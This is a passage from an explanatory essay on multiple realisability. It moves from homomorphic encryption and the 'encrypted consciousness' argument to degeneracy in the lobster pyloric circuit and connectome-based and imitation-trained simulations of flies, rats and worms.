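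*Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* explains that any computation can be expressed as a series of additions and multiplications of bits. An encryption scheme that allows both operations on encrypted bits therefore allows any computation on them. A toy version of a whole-number scheme shows how this can work. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, we add it to a small even number and a multiple of 101. To decrypt the result, we divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

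| Step | Encrypted number | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 as 707 + 4 + 1 | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 as 303 + 2 + 1 | 306 | 3 | 1 |
| Add the encrypted numbers | 1,018 | 8 | 0 |
| Multiply the encrypted numbers | 217,872 | 15 | 1 |

The results are correct, since 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1 for single bits. A person can add and multiply the encrypted numbers without the key. Real schemes use far larger numbers, and encrypting the same bit twice gives different encrypted numbers, so an observer cannot tell when a value repeats.

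The remainders grow with every multiplication, and decryption fails once they exceed the key. Gentry solved this by occasionally refreshing the encrypted values, which means running the decryption procedure under encryption with an encrypted copy of the key. Refreshing adds to the amount of computation, which is already large because each operation on a single bit has become an operation on large numbers.

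This kind of encryption hides the values but not necessarily the program. An examiner could still see which memory cells affect which others, and so could tell that a simulated brain has feedback, but could not see a wave of activity pass through it. To hide these connections too, a programmer could encrypt a description of the program and have a general-purpose interpreter run it.

The encrypted program behaves like the original, except in speed, if its interface includes a device that encrypts each question and decrypts each reply. Without that device and its key, the program only turns one random-looking string into another.

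### A mind run under encryption

Aaronson asked what homomorphic encryption implies for debates about the meaning of computations, but left the question for others to answer. In a later talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, he asked whether a simulation of somebody's brain would still be conscious if we encrypted it and hid the only key in another galaxy. He credits this thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker. Others have taken the talk seriously, although Aaronson told readers not to.

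The most detailed answer comes from a writer on the LessWrong forum, jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*. The argument assumes that an ordinary computer simulation of a brain can be conscious, and proceeds in small steps:

1. Encrypt the simulation and keep the key beside the computer. The encryption is then just an extra layer of software. If a company encrypted its simulated workers and decrypted only their finished work, it would be odd to claim that this had removed their experience of working.
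2. Move the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the computer. It is implausible that one of these centimetres makes the difference between a conscious simulation and an unconscious one.
3. Destroy the key. If this ended the simulation's consciousness, its experience would depend on a distant event that had no effect on it.

The conclusion is that an encrypted simulation is probably conscious even if no key exists anywhere. The second step relies on the lack of a clear dividing line, and this reliance was also the weak point of McDermott's argument that his compiler never removes a program's intelligence. But the encryption argument is stronger, because moving or destroying the key changes nothing inside the computer, whereas McDermott's compiler replaced the model's calculations with stored results.

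The encrypted mind, jessicata argues, knows what it is experiencing, but nobody could efficiently work this out from the physical state of the universe. It would follow that either minds contain facts that go beyond reality as a whole, reality can compute more than physics allows, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. The last two options, which jessicata tentatively favours, would each make strict physicalism false.

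A commenter on *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* objected that this confuses what physics determines with what observers can calculate. The physical state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks to an observer, even if nobody could efficiently calculate its appearance from the positions of all the particles. That difficulty does not imply that physics leaves something out. In reply, jessicata doubted that the rainbow calculation is hard and asked where the computation behind an encrypted experience takes place if recovering that experience is so difficult.

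The computation takes place in the encrypted computer, which needs more steps than an unencrypted one, but still a feasible number. Only reading the result from outside is infeasible. The objection therefore seems right, unless we also assume that anything real must be efficiently readable.

Another commenter proposed that an observer could encrypt a copy of themselves with the public key, which allows anyone to encrypt data, and send the copy in to examine the mind from within. The copy's findings would also be encrypted, so the observer outside would learn nothing. The same commenter later doubted that someone with only the data needed to run the computation could always obtain the public key.

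### Absent structure and hidden structure

An examiner may fail to find a pattern in a program because the pattern is absent or because it is in a form that no feasible examination can uncover. The encrypted mind is an example of hidden structure only if the encrypted values still stand for something definite once the key is gone.

Whether they do is less obvious than it seems, because the decrypted result depends on the key. In the toy scheme, 712 and 306 both decrypt to 1 with the key 101 but to 0 with the key 103. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified version of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular typical person. Such an argument needs a premise like jessicata's, that encryption makes no difference to experience, before it can apply to unencrypted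 simulations. Someone who rejects that premise could accept the ambiguity and still think that ordinary simulations are conscious.

The ambiguity also tends to disappear as the computation goes on. With the wrong key, 103, the product 217,872 decrypts to 1, which would mean that 0 × 0 = 1. The more operations there are, the harder it is for a wrong key to fit them all. Adele Lopez, commenting on jessicata's post, suggested also taking into account how complicated a reading is. With a sufficiently contrived code we could interpret almost any object as running almost any program, but the code itself would have to contain most of the computation, whereas a decryption key is short and stays the same throughout.

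Perturbations give further reason to think that the structure is still there. Suppose we encrypt Kanai and Ma's recurrent system, which has registers *x* and *y*, and replace the value of *y* at every step with an encrypted 0. The decrypted outputs are all 0, just as they are when we hold *y* at 0 in the original. The encrypted system therefore still has a lasting component that plays the role of *y*. We would need the key to read the effect of this change, but not to make it.

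Obfuscation can either hide structure or remove it. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could list all circuits of a given size in a fixed order and replace any circuit of that size with the first one that computes the same function. Laderman's scheme and its rivals, padded to the same size, would then all become the same circuit, and no examiner could recover the original. But this search would take exponential time, and the efficient constructions that cryptographers have proposed still contain the original circuit in encoded form.

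These methods all use extra computation, so a tight computing budget limits how much they can hide. A program that runs almost as fast as the fastest possible unencrypted one, and uses hardly any more memory, cannot be using homomorphic encryption. A polynomial budget does allow it, because encryption multiplies the computation by a large factor but does not make it exponential. Nobody yet knows the minimum computation needed to imitate a person, so an examiner could not use the running time of a program that does so to show that it hides nothing.

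## The lobster's stomach rhythm: one output from many circuits

Nerve circuits with different internal structures can also produce the same output. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and one of their main examples is a small circuit that moves part of a lobster's or crab's stomach. The circuit has so few cells that neuroscientists could count its working versions in a computer model, as mathematicians have counted schemes for multiplying matrices.

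### How the circuit makes its rhythm

A cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the lobster's stomach. According to the website of the neuroscientist Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University, the ganglion has only about 30 large neurons, and biologists know which ones connect to which. Some of these neurons form the pyloric circuit, which makes the muscles of the pylorus, the rear part of the stomach, contract in a one-two-three pattern throughout the animal's life.

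Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the pyloric circuit the spikes come in bursts, and three groups of cells burst in turn:

| Group | Number of cells | Start of burst in an average lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker (one AB and two PD neurons) | 3 | 0 seconds |
| LP neuron | 1 | 0.80 seconds |
| PY neurons | 5 to 8 | 1.14 seconds |
| Pacemaker again | 3 | 1.51 seconds |

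The pacemaker keeps bursting even when experimenters block the signals it gets from the other cells. It inhibits the LP and PY neurons, silencing them. When the burst ends, these neurons rebound, firing because the inhibition has stopped. The LP neuron recovers first because it mostly receives a kind of inhibition that wears off quickly, while the PY neurons mostly receive a slower kind. The PY neurons then inhibit the LP neuron, and soon the pacemaker bursts again.

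### Twenty million model circuits

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these cells and the synapses that connect them to get the right rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model cells, one for each group, joined by seven synapses.

A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on channels in its membrane that let sodium, calcium, potassium and other ions through. The conductance of one kind of channel is a measure of how much current it can carry when fully open, and so roughly of how many such channels the cell has. Prinz and her colleagues gave each cell eight conductances. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell, which make 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto the PY cell could have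 any of six. The number of possible circuits is therefore

150 × 5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup> = 20,250,000.

They simulated all of them, which took several months, and kept those with the right firing order. Then they compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A model passed if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every measure. From the models that passed, they picked a fast, a medium and a slow one, and for each, they collected all the models that differed from it by less than 10% on every measure.

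| Requirement | Models that met it | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Right firing order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Within the lobsters' range on 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Within 10% of the fast model | 534 | 0.003% |
| Within 10% of the medium model | 633 | 0.003% |
| Within 10% of the slow model | 207 | 0.001% |

The models in each of the last three groups have almost the same rhythm, but the strengths of most of their synapses range from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. Each group also includes every version of the LP and PY cells. Only the pacemaker versions differ from group to group, because the pacemaker's own speed largely sets the speed of the circuit.

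The synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell had to stay weak. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the 452,516 models and never exceeded 30 nanosiemens. A likely reason is that in real lobsters the PY neurons usually start firing slightly before the LP neuron stops, which would be difficult if the LP neuron strongly inhibited them. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

The 15 measures thus excluded almost 98% of the models by restricting how properties combine, while leaving nearly every individual property free to vary. For example, if the pacemaker has a weak fast synapse and a strong slow one onto the LP cell, and the reverse onto the PY cell, the PY cell may rebound first, which is the wrong order. Most working models have a strong fast synapse onto the LP cell and a strong slow one onto the PY cell, as real animals do. A biologist who knew only the rhythm could therefore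 make a reasonable guess about some of the synapses, but could not be sure it was right.

The cells were simplified, and the researchers tried only a few values for each property. But a 2026 study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, reported a similar result with a much simpler kind of model neuron. In a set of circuits selected for similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

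### A nearly constant budget

The computing budget explains very little of this variety. Every model had three cells, seven possible synapses and the same list of eight kinds of channel, and the computer solved the same equations for each. None of these circuits needs an extra cell, whereas Block's table and the unrolled networks needed far more parts than the systems they copied.

Some of the models differ in their wiring as well as in their settings, because a synapse with a strength of 0 is a missing synapse. Some cells also lack a kind of channel altogether. Two of the five LP versions, for instance, have no potassium channels that calcium opens. A real animal also has to make its channels and spend energy on pumping ions back across the membrane, but the simulations did not limit energy. A tight limit might exclude some circuits that a limit on the number of cells allows, since the sodium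 conductance of the pacemaker varies fourfold between versions.

### Variation in real animals

Real animals do vary in this way. Marder reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (2018) that experiments on the ganglion have found two- to sixfold differences between animals in many of the properties that matter to the circuit. She concludes that each animal has probably found its own "good enough" solution.

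However, the animals' rhythms are less closely matched than those of the models within 10% of each other. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, which analyses recordings from 346 pyloric circuits, cycle length can vary two- to threefold between lobsters at the same temperature. Each burst still takes up nearly the same share of the cycle, and each cell starts at nearly the same point in it. Some of the measured variation in conductances may therefore be related to differences in speed.

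Conductances in real animals also don't vary independently. In most of the crab ganglion's neurons, the amounts of messenger RNA (the gene copies from which a cell makes its channels) for different channels are correlated. This fits the models, in which the rhythm depends on combinations of properties. It also suggests how animals could arrive at different solutions. If a cell adjusts its channels until its activity is right, natural selection can preserve the adjusting mechanism without fixing the individual conductances.

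Other circuits may vary less. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, a study of the circuit that drives a leech's heartbeat, found that differences in synapses could explain the differences in timing between animals, even if the neurons' own conductances were the same.

### Circuits that come apart when heated

The crab *Cancer borealis*, the species in most of these experiments, cannot regulate its body temperature, and the water around it can range from 8 to 24°C in a day. Heat changes every channel's conductance and how fast it opens and closes, by different amounts for different kinds of channel. Between 7 and 23°C, the rhythm speeds up with heat, but each cell still keeps its place in the cycle.

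Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, went beyond this range. They used a drug to isolate the pacemakers of 14 crabs from the rest of the circuit, then warmed them from 11 to 31°C. The differences in speed between animals did not change significantly up to 19°C, but grew sharply at higher temperatures. Three pacemakers kept speeding up all the way to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. Some of the seven stopped gradually as their oscillations shrank, while others switched abruptly between a full rhythm and none.

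Rinberg and colleagues infer that this diversity comes from differences in the animals' conductances, and their mathematical models of a pacemaker support the inference. Models that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly at high temperatures, and their settings at 11°C determined how each one failed.

Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, found that the rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a very wide range for living tissue, but that sensitivity varied greatly between animals. The effect also occurs outside the stomach. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility to a neural injury* attributes animals' different reactions to the same nerve damage to synaptic differences that had not been apparent in their normal behaviour.

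These experiments resemble the engineer's test of the two tollbooth circuits, which behaved the same way until somebody switched a flip-flop. Heat is much less precise because it acts on every channel at once, so it can show that two circuits differ inside but not where they differ.

Even removing one current (the flow of ions through one kind of channel) can mislead, though it seems more precise. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 model circuits that kept their rhythm from 10 to 25°C. A circuit can change how it works while its output keeps the same pattern. Within a single model, the current that ended a burst at 10°C might no longer do so at 25°C, because another had gradually taken over. Deleting a current could therefore have different effects in the same circuit at different temperatures, and an experimenter who deleted it at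 only one temperature could draw the wrong conclusion about what it does at another.

### One hundred circuits with different weak points

In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) tested more systematically how far each circuit can change before it fails. They added a ninth current that the brain's chemical signals regulate to each model cell, so each circuit had 27 conductances inside its cells and seven at its synapses. They found 100 circuits with similar rhythms and very different conductances by repeatedly selecting and recombining the best candidates.

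They then changed either all 27 of a circuit's internal conductances or all seven of its synapses, each by a separate random amount. They raised the limit on these changes in steps to 100%, where a conductance could fall to zero or double. They used a program trained on 1,200 examples to classify whether the rhythm had survived, and it was wrong in about 2 or 3% of cases.

The 100 circuits differed in how much change they could take before losing their rhythm, but in every one, changes inside the cells did more damage than changes to the synapses. Part of this gap could arise because the test changed 27 numbers in the cells and only seven in the synapses. But when Fournier and colleagues varied only two conductances at a time in two of the circuits, they again found that the synapses tolerated more change.

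So circuits with very different settings can still share an internal feature, in this case which kind of property matters more. The same may not be true of other circuits. All the synapses in this one are inhibitory, and inhibiting a silent cell more strongly has a limited effect. The researchers say that a circuit dominated by excitation, in which neurons make one another fire, might depend more on its synapses.

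### Different settings or different mechanisms

The lobster circuits are a good test of multiple realisability in nervous systems because researchers can measure both their function and their structure, although a stomach rhythm is not a mental state. The circuits seem at first to support Putnam, because hundreds of them produce almost the same rhythm with conductances that differ manyfold.

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that such cases rest on an uneven comparison, because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If "hunger" covers whatever makes an animal look for food, then octopuses and people share it, but an equally coarse description of their brains might find a shared state there too. If we describe their brains in fine detail, we should describe their hunger in fine detail too,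 and it then differs because octopuses and people look for different food in different ways. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental states and brain states to match one to one when both are described at the same level of detail.

The lobster models let us check this by making the description of the rhythm finer. Requiring a match within 10% on 15 measures, instead of only the right firing order, cut the number of models from four million to a few hundred, yet most synapses still varied across their full range.

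Bechtel and Mundale could answer that the description is still too coarse, since it leaves out what the circuits do when heated. If responses to 31°C count as part of the function, many of these circuits no longer have the same function. If sameness of function requires complete equivalence, and not just equivalence under the conditions tested, they may well be right that circuits that differ in structure also differ in function. But they also say that whether two things count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. A crab needs to digest its food at the temperatures of the sea it lives in, and over most of that range circuits with different conductances do the same job.

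Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger object for another reason: they accept that the structures differ but question whether they differ in the right way. On Shapiro's test, which Figdor (2010) quotes in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, two structures are different realisations only if they differ in properties that affect "how they contribute to the capacity under investigation". It would be odd, for instance, to say that two amplifiers work in different ways just because their stages have different settings. The lobster circuits may likewise be one mechanism with different settings.

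Sceptics also use an experiment on ferrets to show how demanding the test is. Researchers redirected signals from the animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomical features of visual cortex. The experiment is therefore not a clear case of the same function in a different structure.

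### The reply from degeneracy

Carrie Figdor answers that neuroscience already has its own concept of multiple realisation, called degeneracy. As biologists define it, degeneracy requires only that structurally different elements perform the same function, which can happen within a single species or even a single brain. She cites brain scans by Cathy Price and Karl Friston of people doing tasks that involve the meanings of words, such as naming pictures. Patients with damage to the areas that were active in healthy people still did the tasks normally, with different brain areas active. Price and Friston concluded that none of the usual areas was necessary.

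This also weakens one of Bechtel and Mundale's arguments. They point out that researchers average brain scans over many people and still get clear results, which suggests that the same areas do the same work in everyone. Figdor shows that an average can hide areas that were active in only some people. Researchers usually dismiss such activity as noise. Prinz and her colleagues make the same complaint about averaging measurements from different animals.

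But Figdor does not count every case of degeneracy as multiple realisation. Two kidneys, for example, do the same job but are copies of one structure. She also considers a stricter rule that requires the different structures to follow the same strategy. People can read a word by recognising it whole or by sounding it out, and under this rule these might be two functions instead of two realisations of one. She thinks the rule may be too strict, and notes that reading would pass Shapiro's own test because the two routes connect different brain areas.

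Some of the differences between the lobster circuits probably pass this test too. If one current ends the burst in one circuit and a different current ends it in another, the circuits produce the rhythm differently, and preventing the burst from ending would require blocking different channels in each. A difference that consists only of having a little more of every channel would not pass. The test therefore divides the 452,516 models into groups, but nobody has counted the groups, and the boundaries may not be sharp. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes that, for single neurons, researchers have shown that the working settings form one connected region, so small steps can lead from one setting to another without losing the activity.

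All these circuits also descend from the same ancestral circuit. *Testing Multiple Readability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that evidence for or against multiple realisability should come from similar traits that evolved separately, not from structures with a shared ancestry. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, compares species in this way. He argues that different physical mechanisms in early vision have converged on the same functional properties, and that we don't need an artificially coarse description to see this. If so, the strongest evidence for Putnam's view comes from comparing distantly related species, though the lobsters show how much circuits can vary even between close relatives.

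### Where the circuits agree

The lobster circuits differ in their parameters, in which currents contribute most at a given moment and, in the models, sometimes in which synapses exist. They share the same types of cell and the same overall procedure, in which a pacemaker silences the other cells and they rebound one after the other. Part of this similarity was built into the models. Prinz and her colleagues used only pacemakers that burst by themselves and only LP and PY cells that rebound, so their search could not have found a circuit that makes the rhythm in another way.

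The circuits also share the three-phase rhythm, an emergent structure that no single cell contains. This doesn't show that behaviour fixes emergent structure in general, because in this circuit the rhythm is the behaviour. The PD, LP and PY neurons connect directly to the stomach muscles, so comparing the circuits' outputs already means comparing the activity of almost every type of cell in them. In an animal with a larger brain, most neurons have no direct connection to a muscle, and two brains could move a body in the same way with different patterns of activity among those neurons.

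## Simulated flies, worms and rats

Simulations of whole animals can test how much of a brain's activity a program must reproduce to move a body as the animal does.

Researchers build these simulations in two ways. Some train a controller to copy recorded movements without constraining how it works inside, which makes the result an imitator. Others start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and see what behaviour follows, which is a step towards an emulation. Several recent projects combine the two, which makes it hard to tell whether the training or the connectome produces the behaviour.

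### Training a controller to copy a fly

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed imitator of a fly in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They used microscope images of a female fruit fly to build a body with 67 rigid parts and 102 independent ways of moving, then placed it in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how forces move jointed bodies. At each step, an artificial neural network receives signals from the body's simulated sensors and a command specifying where the body should go next, then produces the signals that control the joints.

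The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to earn a higher score. Here the score rewarded moving like real flies on video. For walking, the researchers cut about 80 minutes of video into some 16,000 short pieces and kept 3,200 of these for testing. On the test pieces, the typical error in body direction was 4°. The paper lists the typical position error as 0.4 centimetres, which is longer than the model fly and may be a misprint for millimetres. The model kept more legs on the ground when it walked slowly, as real flies do, but it adjusted the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies do not.

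Flight shows how much the interface matters. The researchers gave the controller a basic wing beat and trained it to vary this beat so that the body followed the path of a real fly. They did not score it on matching the real fly's wing angles. Across 56 test flights, the median error in the body's position was about a quarter of a millimetre. But real flies changed their wing-beat frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the model changed its own by about 10 at most. The two are therefore nearly equivalent if only the body's path is compared, but not if wing movements are included. Some of the difference may arise because the recordings came from a larger species that beats its wings more slowly.

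Both controllers are feedforward networks. The simulated fly still has feedback, but it runs through the body, because each movement changes what the sensors register. A feedforward walking controller probably doesn't need an internal rhythm, since the positions of the legs already indicate which part of the step comes next. A real fly also has loops inside its nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* describes a 2026 map of the whole fly nervous system in which many local circuits together coordinate behaviour. Vaxenburg and colleagues do not claim that their controllers copy these circuits. Their fly is an example of what the unfolding argument describes, a feedforward system that does the job of a recurrent one. It doesn't need a new copy of each unit for every moment, because the body stores some of the information that internal loops would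 otherwise carry.

### Many forces, one movement

Different muscle forces can produce the same movement. A person can hold a forearm still with the muscles on both sides of the elbow nearly relaxed or with both tense, and a camera would record the same posture. Physiologists call this Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem. Recordings of movement therefore don't determine the muscle activity, let alone which neurons produced it.

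*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in a general system for training imitators. Its score rewards a close match to the recorded movement and subtracts points for energy use, so the controller learns to match the movement with forces that take less energy. This narrows the choice of forces, but nothing guarantees that the penalty resembles the trade-off a real animal makes.

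Researchers trained controllers for a rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm. The median distance between the rat's tracked points and their targets was about 7 millimetres, less than about 5% of a rat's length. The rat controller had learned from five-second clips, yet about 83% of its runs were still on track after two minutes. Only the worm and the mouse arm have simulated muscles. The rat, fly and stick insect have motors at their joints instead, so their controllers produce commands that no real nerve could send to a muscle.

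### Comparing the controller with a rat's brain

A controller trained to imitate an animal might still come to resemble the brain it replaces. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024, corrected 2025) tested this in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. They trained a network to make a simulated rat copy real rats' movements, then compared the network's activity with recordings from the real rats' motor cortex and dorsolateral striatum, a deeper brain region that also helps control movement.

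The network had to solve an inverse dynamics problem, which means finding the forces that will produce a desired movement. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), scientists believe that brains do this too, for example by turning the planned path of an arm reaching for a cup of coffee into commands to the muscles.

Aldarondo and colleagues found that the network's activity predicted the structure of activity in the rats' brains. They later discovered that a software fault had made them discard many usable neurons. Fixing it increased the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. Their predictions covered 1,788 of the neurons in the striatum and 1,095 of those in the motor cortex. They report that the results did not change and the effects were about as large as before.

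This is the best evidence in these simulations that copying an animal's movement can also reproduce some of its brain activity. This is plausibly because the network and the brain both have to turn similar intended movements into forces on similar bodies, so both need information about posture, speed and upcoming movement. Similarly, any machine that reports whether a binary number is divisible by three has to keep track of the remainder.

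But neurons in these areas vary with the rat's movements, so measurements of the movements would predict some of the activity. Only what the network predicts beyond that is evidence about internal structure. Even then, predicting the activity doesn't show that the network's parts affect one another as the neurons do. In the one-way version of Kanai and Ma's register system, an observer could calculate the missing register *y* perfectly from the two remaining registers, although the wiring was different. A network could likewise contain the information in a rat's neurons without having any unit that does what one of those neurons does.

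### A fly brain built from its wiring

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from an animal's wiring, without training on any behaviour. The model simulates 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fruit fly's central brain.

Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to its resting level when the neuron receives no input. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Firing raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on which chemical signal the neuron probably releases. The researchers took every setting from earlier work except the size of a single synapse's effect.

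The researchers tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. When they activated only those on one side, the MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards the food.

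To test whether the wiring mattered, the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections while keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. So this response depends on specific connections, and a brain with the same number of neurons and a similar mix of connections would usually fail to produce it. Other wiring could still work, since an engineer could connect the sugar-sensing neurons straight to MN9 and get the same response with almost none of the brain.

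A harder test compared the model with real flies cell type by cell type. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to lift:

| Model's prediction | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types don't move the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92, or 87%. The first row, where ten of eleven predictions were correct, is much stronger evidence, because guessing would rarely pick out so many of the 14 types that do move it.

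The model also has two faults that testing its response to sugar alone would not have revealed. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model did not predict this. Phantom inhibits another type, Scapula, which inhibits a type that helps to activate MN9. In a living fly, Phantom may therefore work by silencing Scapula. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. Another type, Usnea, is important in real flies but not in the model. Further experiments suggested that it relies on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

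The sugar test also used very little of the brain. Even strong activation of the sugar-sensing neurons made only 455 neurons fire, fewer than 0.4% of the total, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the other neurons behave correctly.

### What the wiring leaves open

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs or how long its activity lasts. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each excite themselves through the same number of synapses, and a muscle responds to the sum of their activity. After a brief signal to both, A keeps half its activity from one step to the next and B keeps nine-tenths:

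| Step | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 |

If A and B swapped these properties, each neuron's activity would change, but the wiring and the total would stay the same. A biologist therefore couldn't determine which arrangement the animal has from the connectome or the muscle. Recording A alone would be enough, because if A has fallen to 0.5 by step 1, B must be at 0.9.

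In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in larger networks. They used one network, the "teacher", to represent the real nervous system, and trained a "student" with the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. They found that the connectome often isn't enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task, because the student can do what the teacher does with different internal activity.

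*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises this work and explains that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number of neurons needed depends on the brain, because neurons whose activity always rises and falls together give an observer the same information. A thousand of them could reveal less than ten that vary independently.

The fly's visual system is a more encouraging case. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a recurrent network of 64 types of visual neuron with the connections of the real fly. They trained its unknown properties on a task that requires detecting motion, and the network predicted the activity of neurons across the motion pathway. They also showed that this approach is more likely to succeed when each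 neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in real brains do.

A wiring map and a task together can sometimes constrain neural activity enough to predict it, though neither may be enough alone. In the lobster's stomach circuit, by contrast, models with nearly the same output had widely different synapses. In the visual model, the connectome fixed the pattern of connections before training.

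### A fly brain in a fly body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had connected a fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete brain emulation was producing several behaviours. Its video shows a fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats.

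The company soon described its work much more modestly. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain is Shiu's model, with the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few descending neurons (which carry commands from the brain towards the body), and turns that activity into movement.

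| Behaviour | What the wiring supplies | What other parts supply |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron that affects forward speed | Leg movements, from controllers trained to copy real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two neurons involved in steering | The conversion into a turn, and the leg movements |
| Cleaning the antennae | A path from touch-sensing neurons to descending neurons | The movements of the front legs |
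| Feeding | A path from taste neurons to MN9 | The conversion of MN9's activity into movement |

The wiring therefore helps determine when the fly does something, but the controllers determine most of how it moves. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The Transmitter reported that the company had used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account mentions trained controllers only for the movements. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for predicting where the car goes, but an emulation also has to reproduce the engine. Much of the fly's equivalent of the engine is in the nerve cord, which Eon's model leaves out.

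Eon Systems calls the simulated vision "decorative" because it has so little effect on the fly's behaviour. The brain model can activate neurons that trigger escape, but the body does not yet respond to them. The model uses only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and it leaves out learning, hormones and most effects of states such as hunger.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the earlier brain model and now works at Eon, agrees that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". His earlier shuffling test is good evidence that the wiring matters for feeding. Eon's account includes no similar test for walking, and its trained controllers could probably make the body walk if a simple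 command replaced the brain.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only 302 neurons in its most common form and should be much easier to emulate. Researchers have published many simulations of it, and some have combined its wiring with recordings of neural activity to model the whole brain, as *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes. But even in such a small animal some properties remain unknown, and a simulation based on its wiring map can be made to do something no worm has ever done.

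In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the fly body that Vaxenburg and colleagues had built. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They left the worm's wiring unchanged. They trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, and the fly walked realistically.

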